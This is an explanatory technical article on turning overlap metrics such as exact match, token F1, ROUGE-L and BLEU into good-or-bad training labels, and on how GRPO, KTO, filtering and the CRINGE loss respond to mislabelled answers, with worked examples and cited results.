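# Overlap metrics and classifier scores as good-or-bad training labels

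## How word overlap with a reference becomes a training label

An overlap metric scores a text by counting the words, or sequences of words, that it shares with a stored reference. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation built the best-known of these metrics in the early 2000s to grade whole systems. They ran a system over a test set and averaged the scores to see whether a change had helped. Developers of language models have since also used these scores to make training labels. They score a single answer, label it "good" or "bad" depending on the result, and train a model on that label as though a person had rated the answer.

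Developers use word overlap as a training label mostly because human judgement is expensive. They usually bring human judgement into training through a reward model, a second model that learns from people's preferences to score answers. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that this requires large-scale preference data and a powerful model to start from. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, they call training on human feedback "extremely costly and inefficient".

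References often exist already. *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, comes with answers from crowd workers, and its test questions have at least three answers each. Where references are missing, another model can write them. In the pool of 50,000 prompts that Chang and colleagues assembled, people had written 45.2% of the references and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. Scoring takes very little compute, and Chang and colleagues report that it is up to 48 times faster than running a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

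The saving is smaller for more open-ended tasks. A good reference for a complex request can cost more than a preference judgement, as Chang and colleagues concede, and a request for a poem has no single right answer to use as a reference. Habit is probably another reason developers use overlap metrics as training labels. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, with BLEU and ROUGE still among the main ones, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Those figures cover the grading of finished systems, not training, but they do mean that most developers already have the code and the references.

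### The metrics

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals the reference after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes differences that should not matter. The *SQuAD* version of EM ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and accepts a match with any of the references.

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats answer and reference as bags of words, without regard to order. Let *m* be the number of words they share (a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both), *a* the number of words in the answer and *r* the number in the reference. Then

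precision P = m / a

recall R = m / r

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (a + r)

*ZeroSearch* (2025) uses the last form, F1, to train a search agent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer cannot score well by including everything. A 102-word answer that contains a two-word reference has perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.04. When there are several references, the best score is usually taken.

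ROUGE-L brings word order back in. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) gives the definition in current use:

P = LCS / a

R = LCS / r

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

The parameter β sets the weight of recall against precision. It is usually 1, which makes ROUGE-L a harmonic mean of precision and recall, like token F1. On identically normalised text, ROUGE-L can therefore never exceed token F1. Against the reference "Jane Austen", the answer "Austen, Jane" has a token F1 of 1.0, a ROUGE-L of 0.5 and an exact match of 0.

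BLEU counts sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length *n* it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the answer's n-word sequences that occur in a reference, with a cap so that an answer repeating "Jane" ten times earns credit for it only as often as the reference has it. BLEU has no recall term. A brevity penalty (BP) does that work. With the usual equal weights,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

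BP = 1 if a > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/a)

An answer half as long as the reference keeps about 37% of its score. Because the four precisions are multiplied together, the whole score is zero if any one of them is zero. Many implementations, including the one used in *BLEUBERI*, add a small correction (smoothing) to prevent this.

BLEU can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Jane Austen wrote Pride and Prejudice" and the answer is "Charlotte Brontë wrote Pride and Prejudice". The precisions for one- to four-word sequences are 4/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is about 0.51. The correct answer "The novelist was Jane Austen" shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so without smoothing it scores 0.

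Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed BERTScore as an alternative. It compares words by the similarity of their contextual embeddings rather than by whether they are identical. A contextual embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word in its sentence.

In *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (2019), Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues noted that BLEU and ROUGE can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings and low scores to paraphrases. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, ROUGE correlated with the ratings at 0.47 and BLEU at 0.31, compared with 0.92 for a neural model that had the advantage of training on the same benchmark. Later evidence is more mixed. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU came close to strong reward models at picking which of two answers people preferred, though that is a different task from deciding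 whether one answer is good.

### From score to label

The conversion takes four steps. A program normalises the answer and the reference, computes the score *s*, compares it with a cutoff τ, and stores the label:

label = good if s ≥ τ, otherwise bad

Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference is "Jane Austen". A model gives four different answers. Normalisation lowercases the text and removes "the", leaving eight words in the long second answer. Two of them match the two-word reference, so the answer's F1 is 2 × 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.4. "Jane Eyre" shares one of its two words with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

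| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Label at cutoff 0.4 | Label at cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | yes | 1 | 1.0 | good | good |
| It was written by the English novelist Jane Austen | yes | 0 | 0.4 | good | bad |
| Jane Eyre | no | 0 | 0.5 | good | good |
| Charlotte Brontë | no | 0 | 0 | bad | bad |

No cutoff separates the right answers from the wrong ones, because "Jane Eyre", a wrong answer, scores higher than the full sentence, a right one. Any cutoff low enough to admit the sentence also admits "Jane Eyre". The sentence scores lower because of its length. An answer of *n* words that contains the whole two-word reference has an F1 of 4 / (n + 2), so a correct answer longer than six words scores below 0.5, which is the score of "Jane Eyre".

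Names cause similar trouble in short answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* that "Lionel Andrés Messi", "Messi" and "Leo Messi" all fail an exact match with "Lionel Messi". Under token F1 they score 0.8, 0.67 and 0.5. But "not Jane Austen" also scores 0.8 against "Jane Austen", because the formula penalizes an extra "not" as much as an extra middle name. "Jane Eyre" scores 0.5 against "Jane Austen", the same as "Leo Messi" against "Lionel Messi". Adding aliases to the list of references fixes the scores for Messi's names, but "not Jane Austen" still scores 0.8.

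One way round the length problem is to check only whether the answer contains the reference. Wang and colleagues did this for chat models, whose answers are too long for exact match. The check labels all four answers in the Austen example correctly, but it would also accept "Not Jane Austen but Charlotte Brontë". *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) applies the same check to lower-cased text. It reports that a short reference can match inside an unrelated word, as "Eton" would inside "Princeton", and that for some models the search also covered text generated after the answer had ended. Its program did not remove punctuation, so a missing full stop in "St. Louis" would be enough to reject a correct answer. A refusal to answer got the same label as a false statement unless it happened to contain the reference.

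Small choices in the first step can affect the label. If the program keeps "the" in the Austen sentence, its F1 drops from 0.4 to 0.36. The choice of cutoff has a larger effect. With ROUGE-L as the score, *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) counts an answer as truthful above 0.3, while *HIDE and Seek* (2025) requires more than 0.5. Both the Austen sentence and "Jane Eyre" would pass the first cutoff and fail the second. Both papers use the labels to build or test detectors of hallucinations (fluent but false statements), not to train the answering model. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses a token-F1 cutoff of 50 on a scale of 100, which it calls a "dataset-specific proxy", and labels answers above it correct and those below it incorrect. "Jane Eyre" scores exactly 50, so the rule as stated doesn't label it.

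The program stores only the label, so the score is lost unless someone saves it separately. "Jane Austen", which scored 1.0, and "Jane Eyre", which scored 0.5, then appear in the training data as equally good answers.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

To measure how accurate the labels are, someone has to decide separately which answers are acceptable, normally by asking people. Each answer then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was labeled good or bad and whether it was judged acceptable.

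| | Labelled good | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer | rightly accepted | wrongly rejected |
| Unacceptable answer | wrongly accepted | rightly rejected |

Two rates follow from the table:

rate of wrongly rejected answers = acceptable answers labelled bad / all acceptable answers

rate of wrongly accepted answers = unacceptable answers labelled good / all unacceptable answers

The Austen example has two acceptable and two unacceptable answers. A cutoff of 0.4 accepts both acceptable answers but also one unacceptable answer. A cutoff of 0.5 rejects one acceptable answer and still accepts one unacceptable answer, which is no better than tossing a coin. Any cutoff above 0.5, up to 1.0, rejects one acceptable answer and both unacceptable ones, as does exact match. Raising the cutoff can never reduce the number of wrong rejections or increase the number of wrong acceptances. No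 cutoff in this example eliminates both kinds of error.

Many papers use the term "false positive" for one of these errors, but which one depends on what the authors were looking for. It means a wrong answer that passes when the goal is to check correctness, but it may mean a correct answer that the detector flags when the goal is to find hallucinations.

The two error rates have different denominators, which matters when acceptable answers are rare. Suppose a model produces 100 answers to hard questions, of which 10 are acceptable, and the labelling rule wrongly rejects 20% of the acceptable answers and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. The rule labels 17 answers as good, of which 8 are acceptable and 9 are not. Its accuracy is 89%, but more than half of the answers it labels good are unacceptable. For the same reason, a rule that works well on a strong model's answers may work badly on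 a weak model's.

People's answers can fail an exact-match test. *SQuAD* estimated human performance by treating the second answer to each question as a prediction and scoring it against the others. These answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches occurred because one person included a phrase that another left out, as with "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". Few came from real disagreement. An exact-match label would have marked those answers bad. Such labeling errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on a feature of the answer, here its length, which a model can learn to change.

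### Label, continuous reward and comparison

The methods described so far turn the score into a yes-or-no label. Developers also use the score without a cutoff in two ways, which produce a different kind of error.

Labels are common in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes those with a higher reward more likely. The reward can have just two values. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic reward for an agent that reads scientific papers as 1 if the extracted answer equals the reference and 0 if it does not. *R1-Searcher* (2025) tests a reward of +1 for an exact match and −1 otherwise.

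A continuous reward uses the score unchanged. *R1-Searcher* also tests F1 in this form, *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses F1 for answers in the right format and −1 for the rest, and *BLEUBERI* uses BLEU in a similar way. The Austen sentence now gets 0.4 instead of the 0 it would get from exact match. This reward doesn't accept or reject answers, so strictly speaking it can't do either wrongly, but it still ranks "Jane Eyre" above the correct sentence. Wan and colleagues note more generally that exact match penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, while F1 can give misleadingly high scores to false answers that share many words with the reference.

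Mixed designs exist as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares exact match, plain F1, and F1 with a floor:

reward = F1 if F1 > 0

reward = 0.1 if F1 = 0 and the format is correct

reward = 0 if F1 = 0 and the format is wrong

Under the third scheme, a well-formatted "Charlotte Brontë" receives 0.1. This floor replaces the F1 score instead of adding to it. A correct answer that names Jane Austen in more than 38 words therefore scores lower than a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the reference, because its F1 is below 0.1. Search agents usually give much shorter final answers, so this may never happen in practice.

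When two answers are compared, only the order of their scores matters. Chang and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt from a website where users vote for the better of two, and labeled the answer with the higher BLEU score the winner. In the Austen example, token F1 ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in three of the four pairs. The exception is the full sentence paired with "Jane Eyre". Token F1 also ranks "Jane Austen" above the full sentence, although both are correct and a user might well prefer the sentence.

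A metric can rank two answers correctly and still label them badly. One prompt in *BLEUBERI* asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer that people preferred, which had the two language headings and the figure 6.1, scored 0.18 and the other scored 0.10, so the metric ranked them correctly. A cutoff of 0.3 or 0.5 would label both answers bad and lose the difference between them. The same cutoff has to work across prompts, but BLEU scores are far lower for long free-form answers than for a two-word name. Conversely, a label that is right on average gives little information about which of two good answers is better.

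The form of the feedback can matter even when the answers stay the same. *Bathys* (2026), a report on training a search agent, uses the same pool of examples with two training methods. One method, KTO, takes single examples marked desirable or undesirable, while the other, DPO, takes pairs of a chosen and a rejected example. KTO gave the better model. This is weak evidence for yes-or-no labels in general, because the training method changed along with the form of the data. Since the marks were based on completeness and supporting evidence rather than word overlap, the result is no evidence for labels from F1 or BLEU.

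Some training methods also fall under more than one of the three uses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes a label or a continuous reward for each of several answers to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average, so it in effect compares the answers. If the group consists of the Austen sentence, "Jane Eyre" and "Charlotte Brontë", exact match gives three zeros and the model learns nothing from the prompt. F1 gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so GRPO reinforces "Jane Eyre" most strongly.

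## How a good-or-bad label changes a model

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, and training on labels shifts those probabilities. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with *y*. Models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, shows that several common training methods update the model in the same form:

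change in parameters ∝ w × ∇ log π(y | x)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) makes the answer *y* more likely. The label affects the update only through the weight *w*, which sets the size and sign of the step. A positive weight makes the answer more likely, a negative one less likely, and with a weight of zero the answer has no direct effect. *DeepSeekMath* points out that these methods rely completely on the reward, although about 20% of the labels in one carefully annotated mathematics dataset are wrong.

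### Keeping only the good answers

The simplest method is to throw the bad answers away. A developer samples several answers to each prompt, discards those labelled bad and fine-tunes the model on the rest, as if a person had written them. Papers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning or RAFT; "filtering" will do here. It maximises

L = Σ I(y) × log π(y | x)

where I(y) is 1 if the label is good and 0 if it is bad.

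With a token-F1 cutoff of 0.5, filtering keeps "Jane Austen" and "Jane Eyre" and drops "Charlotte Brontë" and the full sentence "It was written by the English novelist Jane Austen". Keeping "Jane Eyre" trains the model on a false answer, which is worse than losing one correct example. Filtering therefore works better with a strict metric than with a lenient one, provided that enough answers remain. Exact match would keep only "Jane Austen", which is correct.

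The answers can come from a fixed starting model or from the current version of the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two, using yes-or-no labels for correct final answers in mathematics. Both sources worked about equally well early in training, but later on, answers from the current version worked clearly better.

### Raising and lowering probabilities

Policy-gradient methods use the reward itself as the weight. They try to increase the average reward J, whose gradient is

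∇J = E[ r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over prompts and over the answers the model samples. The plainest version goes by the name REINFORCE. If good answers get a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, it is the same as filtering the model's latest answers. Many developers use +1 and −1 instead. A bad label then has a negative weight, and training lowers the probability of the full sentence, which filtering would only have thrown away. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe this as fine-tuning on the good answers and "unlearning" the bad ones.

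Probabilities must add up to one, so when filtering makes "Jane Austen" and "Jane Eyre" more likely, the other answers become less likely, including the discarded sentence. For the same reason, ∇ log π is zero when averaged over all the answers a model might give. Rewards of +1 and −1 therefore move the model in the same direction on average as rewards of 1 and 0, with steps twice as large.

This equivalence holds only on average over many fresh samples. In practice, a developer samples a few answers per prompt and often takes several steps on the same batch, so it matters whether a particular correct answer was dropped or pushed down. The equivalence fails completely when the developer trains on a stored set of old answers.

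A label also applies to the whole answer. The usual setup gives every token the same weight, so a bad label on the full sentence lowers the probability of "Jane Austen" as well as the seven words before it. The label doesn't show that the name was right and the extra words caused the low score.

### GRPO and the Austen answers

GRPO's comparison with the group's average takes the form of an advantage, which replaces the raw reward. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

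Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ] − β × KL

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. Clipping stops one batch from moving the model too far. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. On the first step of a new batch, ρᵢₜ is 1, so the advantage alone determines whether an answer's probability goes up or down.

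The four Austen answers form a small group with continuous F1 scores of 1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0. The mean score is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.356, so the full-sentence answer has an advantage of (0.4 − 0.475) / 0.356, or about −0.21. The table lists the other advantages.

| Reward | Jane Austen (correct) | Full sentence (correct) | Jane Eyre (wrong) | Charlotte Brontë (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
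| Correct labels: 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Exact match: 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| F1, cutoff 0.4: 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| F1, cutoff 0.5: 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Continuous F1: 1, 0.4, 0.5, 0 | +1.47 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −1.33 |

The cutoff of 0.5 does the most damage. It pushes the full sentence down as hard as "Charlotte Brontë" and pushes "Jane Eyre" up as hard as "Jane Austen". Exact match at least pushes "Jane Eyre" down, but it treats the correct sentence the same way as the two wrong answers. Removing the cutoff shrinks both errors a great deal without repairing the ranking: the correct sentence still goes down slightly and "Jane Eyre" still goes up slightly. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which makes every number in the table about 13% smaller and changes no sign.)

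Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarer labels larger advantages. If only one answer in a group of eight is labelled good, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 when half the group is good. A single wrongly accepted answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced unusually strongly, and a single wrongly rejected answer to an easy question is penalised unusually strongly. With a continuous reward, the division also removes the scale of the scores. If the group is the full sentence and three copies of "Charlotte Brontë", the rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and the sentence gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had received a perfect score.

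*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the trade-off in removing the standard deviation. Keeping it favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. Dropping it, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, reduces the weight of questions that the model almost always gets wrong, where a rare correct answer may be worth a lot. Neither choice corrects a bad metric. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

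Xiong and colleagues tested how much the bad answers contribute by training two models on mathematics problems. A program checked each final answer and gave a label of +1 or −1. The table shows the models' average accuracy on three benchmarks, in percent. "Corrected filtering" adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping to plain filtering.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
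| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtering | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Corrected filtering | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Corrected filtering, which never trains on a bad answer, came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but GRPO overtook it later. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because a model that trains only on accepted answers soon stops trying different ones. Training on bad answers as well seems to slow that down. With word-overlap labels, the model would presumably settle early on whatever wording the metric accepts, but the experiment did not test that. *DeepSeekMath* had also found GRPO ahead of filtering, but its GRPO used continuous scores from a reward model while its filtering used yes-or-no labels, so the comparison changed both the training method and the kind of label.

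### Groups without a signal

When every answer in a group gets the same label, every reward equals the group's mean, so the numerator of the advantage formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are then zero, and the prompt affects the model only through the drift penalty. This is reasonable when the labels are right, since they give no evidence about which answer is better, but it wastes the prompt when they are wrong. For example, if a model always answers correctly but in full sentences, exact match could label every answer bad, and the model would learn nothing from those labels.

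Labeling a wrong answer good can also leave a group with no training signal. At a cutoff of 0.4, "Jane Austen", the full sentence and "Jane Eyre" are all labeled good, so training on that group doesn't make "Jane Eyre" less likely.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a rule-based mathematics checker with yes-or-no labels rejects every answer to a question when at least one is correct. The models were trained on 5,000 hard questions, with eight answers to each. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions. When language models rechecked the rejected answers, that figure fell to 35%. About three in ten of the groups marked entirely wrong therefore contained a correct answer that received no credit. The gap narrowed later in training. These figures don't carry over to exact match or F1, which make different mistakes.

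Unlike GRPO, plain policy gradients with rewards of +1 and −1 and no group average to subtract push down every answer in a group labelled entirely bad, including any that are correct. When Xiong and colleagues removed prompts whose answers were all wrong from plain policy-gradient training of the LLaMA model, the reward rose considerably, whereas removing prompts with only correct answers did little. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over the plain method comes from ignoring groups that are entirely wrong. But subtracting the group's mean also gives those groups a weight of zero, and doing only that did not improve the reward, which fits poorly with their conclusion.

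Gupta and Joshi note that a method called DAPO filters out uniform groups, which are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. Filtering saves computation but can't recover a correct answer that the metric rejected.

A continuous reward rarely produces ties, so it rarely leaves a group without a signal, but the signal may reflect something other than correctness. For example, the correct answers "Jane Austen", "By Jane Austen", "Jane Austen wrote it" and the full sentence have F1 scores of 1, 0.8, 0.67 and 0.4. Labels that marked all four as correct would leave the model unchanged. Continuous F1 instead gives them advantages of about +1.30, +0.38, −0.23 and −1.45, so the model can learn only to use fewer words from this group.

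### KTO

Stored feedback often has only one marked answer per prompt, and GRPO needs more than one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for such data (*KTO*, 2024). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired the formula.

KTO compares the model π with a frozen copy π₀ from before training. Let

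r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

z = r − z₀

where z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the copy. The loss for one example is

λ_D × [1 − σ(βz)] if the label is good

λ_U × [1 − σ(−βz)] if the label is bad

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering the loss makes a good example more likely and a bad one less likely. In terms of the general form at the start of the section, the weight is

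w = ± λ × β × σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz))

with a plus for good labels and a minus for bad ones. KTO therefore trains against a wrongly rejected answer, even if no other answer to that prompt is in the data.

This weight gives KTO some protection against wrong labels because it is greatest when z is 0 and shrinks as z moves away from 0 in either direction. If someone has labelled a false answer good, but the rest of the data has already made that answer much less likely, z is strongly negative and the label has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO avoids fitting some mislabelled examples in this way, but acknowledge that it may also neglect correct examples that are hard to learn.

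The protection is probably slight for short answers. Before training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so z is 0 and every wrong label has the maximum weight. With the usual β of 0.1, the weight falls to about a fifth of its maximum when z reaches −30. Leaving z₀ aside, a 300-token answer reaches −30 if the probability of each token drops by about 10%, but the probability of a short answer like "Jane Eyre" would have to fall by a factor of about ten trillion. With a larger β, a smaller drop is enough, and the paper recommends values of up to 0.5 for models that are already good.

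Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when people disagree about which of two answers is better, KTO shifts probability towards the one the majority prefers, as long as good and bad labels have equal weight. This helps with human ratings, where the majority can outvote one person's mistake. An overlap metric always gives the same answer the same label. It accepts "Jane Eyre" against the reference "Jane Austen" every time, so repeating the labelling doesn't correct the error.

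The two λ weights need some care when the metric is strict. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting them so that the good examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. If exact match labels one answer in eleven good, each good example should then count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one, and any answer wrongly labeled good gets the same extra weight.

For feedback that comes as scores, the KTO paper suggests using a cutoff and giving more weight to examples with extreme scores. Weighting by distance from a cutoff of 0.5 would work well on the Austen answers. "Jane Eyre" lies exactly on the cutoff and would have no weight, while the full sentence would have a fifth of the weight of "Charlotte Brontë". The paper's experiments did not test this approach. Their yes-or-no labels came from splitting each preference pair into a good and a bad example, and KTO matched or beat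 DPO on the same data.

There is little recent evidence on how wrong labels affect KTO. *SeaPO* (2025) includes a test in which the bad example was picked at random from the answers left over after choosing a good one, so it may well have been correct. Training on this data gave slightly unstable results with DPO and a modest improvement with KTO. Both methods did better when the bad examples contained deliberately inserted errors, and KTO still did better than DPO. This suggests that KTO works better than DPO when correct answers are labelled bad, but the test did not vary the share of wrong labels, and the labels did not come from word overlap. KTO is still in use, for example in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which builds on its loss to train models that write code, using yes-or-no labels.

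### The CRINGE loss

An older family of methods works on the individual tokens of bad examples. Unlikelihood training, from 2019, was among the first ways to train language models on good-or-bad labels. For each token *t* of a bad answer it adds the loss −log(1 − p(t)), which falls as the token becomes less likely. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, proposed contrasting the token with an alternative instead. At each position in a bad answer, the method samples another token from the model's own top predictions and applies the loss

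L_bad = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁻ is the model's raw score for the token in the bad answer and s⁺ its score for the alternative. Good answers get the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the total is

L = L_good + α × L_bad

with α setting how much the bad examples count.

The CRINGE loss pushes hard against a wrongly rejected answer, especially if the model was sure of it. Suppose that after "the English novelist Jane" the model gives "Austen" a probability of 0.95 and the sampled alternative 0.02. The downward push on the score of "Austen" is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or about 0.98 out of a possible 1. A policy gradient with a reward of −1 would push it down by only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Once the token has become rare, CRINGE's push weakens and becomes the smaller of the two, while the policy gradient keeps pushing unless clipping stops it. The sampled alternative may also be wrong, since one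 of the model's other top predictions after "Jane" might be "Eyre".

Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. They fine-tuned BlenderBot 2, a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, and measured token F1 against replies written by people. The original model scored 14.9. Unlikelihood training raised the score to 17.5, and CRINGE raised it to 17.8. A further round of training, in which a classifier labelled the model's own replies, left the average at 17.8 and lowered the score on unfamiliar topics from 18.4 to 17.8.

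People supplied the labels here, and word overlap was used only to measure success, so a higher score does not establish that people would have liked the replies better. The comparison also included no model fine-tuned on the good replies alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bad ones. Xiong and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2025, for mathematics and with newer training methods, and found that the bad answers added less than one percentage point.

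## Metrics used in place of users' ratings

Researchers who wanted to train systems on users' feedback often had no users to ask, so they simulated the feedback. A system produced a translation or an answer, a program scored it against a reference that the system never saw, and training treated the score as a user's rating. The studies below date from 2016 to 2023, and their translation networks and answer extractors were far weaker than today's language models. Recent search agents also use F1 as a reward, but not as a substitute for a user's rating. Several of the earlier researchers also collected ratings from people, so their work still allows some comparison between the metrics and human ratings.

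Most of these simulations use bandit feedback, in which the system learns how good its own output was but not what a better one would have looked like. A user who rates a translation gives the same limited information. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) already describes scoring against hidden references as the standard design.

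### Distorting BLEU to resemble human ratings

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, objected that earlier simulations were too easy because the system received the exact score it had to improve. People give coarse ratings, disagree with one another and can be harsh or generous, so Nguyen and colleagues distorted the scores before training on them.

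Their networks translated TED talks into English from German and Chinese. Each network first trained on nearly 190,000 sentences with reference translations. It then translated about 165,000 sentences once each, and its only feedback was a continuous score for each translation, a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. With undistorted scores, this second stage raised the average BLEU of these translations by 2.82 points from 38.26 for German and by 1.08 points from 32.79 for Chinese.

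For a BLEU score *s* between 0 and 1, the three distortions are

coarse score = round(g × s) / g

noisy score = s + random error with variance λ × σ(s)²

skewed score = s^ρ

The first leaves only g + 1 possible ratings. In the second, σ(s) is the spread of individual ratings around their average, which Nguyen and colleagues estimated from crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations. This spread is close to zero at both ends of the scale and largest in the middle, where a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get 20 or 80 from one person. Setting λ to 1 reproduces this spread. In the third, ρ above 1 imitates a harsh rater and ρ below 1 a generous one.

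| Distortion | Effect on the gain in average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Six or more rating levels | none |
| Two levels (0 or 1) | smaller, but still at least one point |
| Noise with a fifth of the human variance | none |
| Noise with the full human variance | about 30% smaller |
| Mild harshness or generosity | at most about 10% smaller |
| Extreme harshness (ρ = 4) | up to 35% smaller |

The two-level case is closest to a good-or-bad label because rounding to 0 or 1 sets a cutoff of 0.5. Most sentence scores are well below 0.5, so most translations counted as bad, but the networks still improved. Extremely harsh scoring hurt training more because it turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, which is hard to tell from zero.

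These results are encouraging about noisy ratings, but they are weak evidence about raters who want something BLEU doesn't measure. Rounding and skewing never put a worse BLEU score above a better one, and the random errors average out to zero, so they make individual training steps less reliable without changing the average direction. The simulated ratings were always distorted BLEU scores, and Nguyen and colleagues measured success in undistorted BLEU. They acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the sentence, which their simulation doesn't account for.

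The gains also call for caution because the networks had already seen over 95% of the second-stage sentences, with references, in the first stage. When the second stage used unseen sentences, BLEU over the whole test set rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. One more pass of ordinary training on references raised it by 1.48 and 1.18, so training on scores alone worked about as well as training on full translations.

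Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, used simulated ratings to learn which of eight translation systems to use for each sentence, without changing the systems themselves. The ratings were BLEU scores rounded to a scale of 1 to 5. On a shuffled mixture of talks, patents and general text, the best selection method reached 46.9 BLEU, compared with 34.2 for the best single system. The method was also robust to distortions like those of Nguyen and colleagues. But different systems were much better at different kinds of text, so even a crude score was enough to choose between them. Detecting small improvements within one system needs a more accurate score.

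### Star ratings on eBay

Real customers' ratings were much harder to learn from than simulated ones. eBay showed Spanish-speaking shoppers machine-translated product titles and invited them to rate the translations from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained on a log of about 148,000 ratings for 69,412 titles, using each title's average rating as a continuous reward. They also ran a simulation on 62,162 titles with reference translations, using sentence-level BLEU as the reward.

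The table gives BLEU on a separate test set of product titles, where the network scored 28.38 before this training. The direct method trains only on the logged translations and their rewards. The second method also trains a model to predict rewards for translations that nobody rated.

| Reward | Direct method | With predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' stars | 28.19 | 28.41 |
| Customers' stars, shuffled | 28.19 | not tested |
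| Simulated BLEU | 30.19 | 31.11 |
| Simulated BLEU, shuffled | 28.20 | not tested |

Shuffling the star ratings among the translations did not change BLEU, so the network had learned nothing useful from them. The gain from the simulated scores disappeared when those scores were shuffled. The simulation served as a control by showing that the training methods worked when the reward was clean, which suggests that the ratings caused the failure.

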